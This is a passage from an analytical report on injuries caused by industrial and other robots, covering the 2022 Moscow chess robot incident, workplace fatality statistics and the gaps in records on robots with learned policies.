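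People have also bypassed guards that would have worked. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. Opening the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada climbed over it. His colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off. In 1984, a US machine operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the gate that would have stopped the robot. The robot's back end, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him. Neither robot needed better sight or touch for its guard to work, but both guards protected only people who entered through the gate.

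### A child's finger at the Moscow Chess Open

The accident most relevant to gentle gripping happened in July 2022, when a robot at the Moscow Chess Open broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The robot, a large mechanical arm, was playing three games at once, according to FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022). In the video, as described by The Washington Times (2022), the robot removed a piece, the boy quickly put one of his own on the same square, and the gripper came down for the new piece and closed on his finger instead.

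Adults rushed in and took about 15 seconds to free the boy's finger from the robot. BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* reports that four adults helped and that the boy finished the tournament in a cast. They seem to have freed him by force rather than with a release switch. Even with a switch, a seven-year-old with one hand caught would have needed someone nearby who knew how to use it.

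The organisers put much of the blame on the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that players have to give the robot time to answer and that the boy had hurried. He also said that the federation had only rented the robot and that its operators had apparently "overlooked" the problem, as translated in PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger*. His deputy, Sergei Smagin, said the boy had probably broken the safety rules because he was short of time. Smagin called it the first incident in the robot's 15 years, according to The Moscow Times (2022).

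A rule that children must wait is a poor safeguard in a game played against the clock. The 15-year record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the robot had played 1,000 games a year, one injury in 15,000 games would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 3,200. And if most opponents were patient, the record is little evidence of how safe the robot is with hurried ones.

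It remains unclear what the robot could sense. It must have had some way to detect its opponent's moves, perhaps a camera or a board with a sensor under each square. A sensor under the square would register the new piece but not the fingers still holding it. A camera could have captured the fingers, but this would have helped only if the program checked the image again before the gripper closed. If the program had already fixed the next movement, the robot would have completed it regardless of the fingers, like a learned policy in the middle of an action chunk. The video is consistent with each of these explanations.

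The robot could have been safe without recognising a finger. A light barrier along the boy's edge of the board could have stopped the arm whenever a hand, a sleeve, a pawn or anything else crossed the barrier during the robot's turn.

A low cap on the grip force might also have prevented the fracture. With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a two-finger gripper needs about 0.5 N per finger to hold a 50 g chess piece. A 5 N cap would allow ten times that force and still not break a person's finger. Capping the grip force protects a thin plastic cup, and in this case it would protect a person too, as long as the cap held even when the controller failed.

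This assumes that the squeeze broke the bone. The arm's downward push or the struggle to pull the finger out could have broken it instead. FOX 9 saw no severe twisting by the robot after it had gripped the finger. A measurement of the gripper's force would help decide between these explanations, but the news accounts don't give one.

Once the finger was in the gripper, stopping the arm would not have been enough. A chess robot's gripper should open as soon as anyone presses the stop button or the power fails, because a falling pawn hurts nobody. The choice between holding on and letting go is harder when the gripper is holding a flask of acid.

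### The work people are doing when robots hurt them

Accident statistics suggest that the deaths during checks and restarts are typical. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched national records of fatal work injuries for cases involving robots. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed accidents in South Korea, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA. The table also includes the national figures that The Asia Business Daily published after the Goseong death.

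| Source | Country and years | Cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 24 during maintenance |
| Lee, Shin and Lim | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 46% in operation, 43% in maintenance, 11% in installation or preparation |
| The Asia Business Daily | South Korea, 2011–2020 | 355 casualties, including 29 deaths | 53% caught or pinched, 34% collisions |
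| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | US, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 with stationary robots, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso |

The records Layne used describe the maintenance task in 17 of the 24 deaths. In 12 of those, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Korean accidents counted as "in operation" often involved similar work. Lee, Shin and Lim explain that they mostly happened during irregular tasks, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether products were in good order.

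Some cases in Layne's paper closely resemble those above. In one, a robotic platform struck a worker after somebody or something accidentally tripped a light sensor. In another, a worker was pulling debris out of a driverless forklift when it started up again.

The figures show where accidents happen but not how dangerous an hour of each task is, because nobody recorded how long people spent on each task. For example, if maintenance made up 5 per cent of the time that US workers spent within reach of robots, Layne's figures would imply that an hour of maintenance was about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work.

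It is also unclear whether maintenance is becoming more dangerous. The share of deaths recorded as involving maintenance rose from 42 per cent in 1992–2004 to 73 per cent in 2005–2017. But the later records are more detailed, which may explain the rise. They include the type of robot in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent earlier.

Lee, Shin and Lim attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, most often entering or reaching into a dangerous place. Focusing on this last step before the injury can draw attention away from the safeguard that should have made it harmless. If the gate has a working switch, the same behaviour only stops production. They would presumably classify the Ottogi death as "random operation by others", though a padlock could have prevented it. They also examine the causes of unsafe behaviour, such as haste, fatigue and tight deadlines.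 None of the three company risk assessments they examined covered such pressures.

Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and shutting the robot down completely, with lockout, for any non-routine work. This advice fits the Ottogi case well but is less suited to sensor checks, some of which need a moving robot. Robots that handle fragile objects have many sensors to check, because lenses get dirty, readings drift and gel fingertips wear out. In a warehouse with 100 robots, staff who changed each robot's fingertips once a week would reach into a gripper 5,200 times a year. Fingertips that lasted twice as long would halve that number, which is a reason to count durability as a benefit to people as well as to the fruit.

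### Why there are few records on touch and learned policies

Robots are hard to identify in official statistics because, as Layne points out, they have no clear definition and the US codes for the source of an injury do not separate them from other machines. Layne's count therefore relied on searching short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checking the results by hand. An earlier count by Layne's employer, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found at least 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. Layne found only 41 over a period two years longer. Stricter checking may explain the difference.

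Layne's count is also old. It ends in 2017, when learned policies for handling objects were mostly confined to laboratories, but NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites it. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. The study does not report whether the robots had touch sensing or what type of control program they used.

Searching for the word "AI" would not fill the gap, because a count of entries in the AI Incident Database would include a machine that the police said was not an advanced AI robot. *Stacking robot fatally crushes employee in South Korea* (2023), the database's entry on the Goseong death, includes a newspaper report headlined with the claim that the robot mistook the man for a box of vegetables.

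Records that sort injuries by their immediate source are least likely to show a robot's role when the injury began with a damaged item. They could list injuries from the punctured can of bear repellent under the chemical rather than "robot". Cuts from a glass that a gripper broke an hour earlier would be even harder to trace to the robot.

Companies know more about tests and near misses than they publish. The public learned of the claim that Figure AI's humanoid exceeded the force needed to fracture a skull only because a former employee sued. Public registers such as The Machine Record can collect court documents and news reports, but they cannot include near misses that nobody reports outside the company.

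For now, a lack of known injuries from robots with learned policies is weak evidence that they are safe, because few such robots are near people and there is no reliable way to identify them in the statistics. To explain an injury, an investigator would need to know what the sensors registered in the seconds before it, which movement the policy had selected, how hard the gripper and arm were pressing, and whether the gate was open. The recording duty in the EU's Machinery Regulation covers only software-based safety systems, so if a manufacturer has kept a learned policy outside the safety function, there may be no record of why the robot moved.
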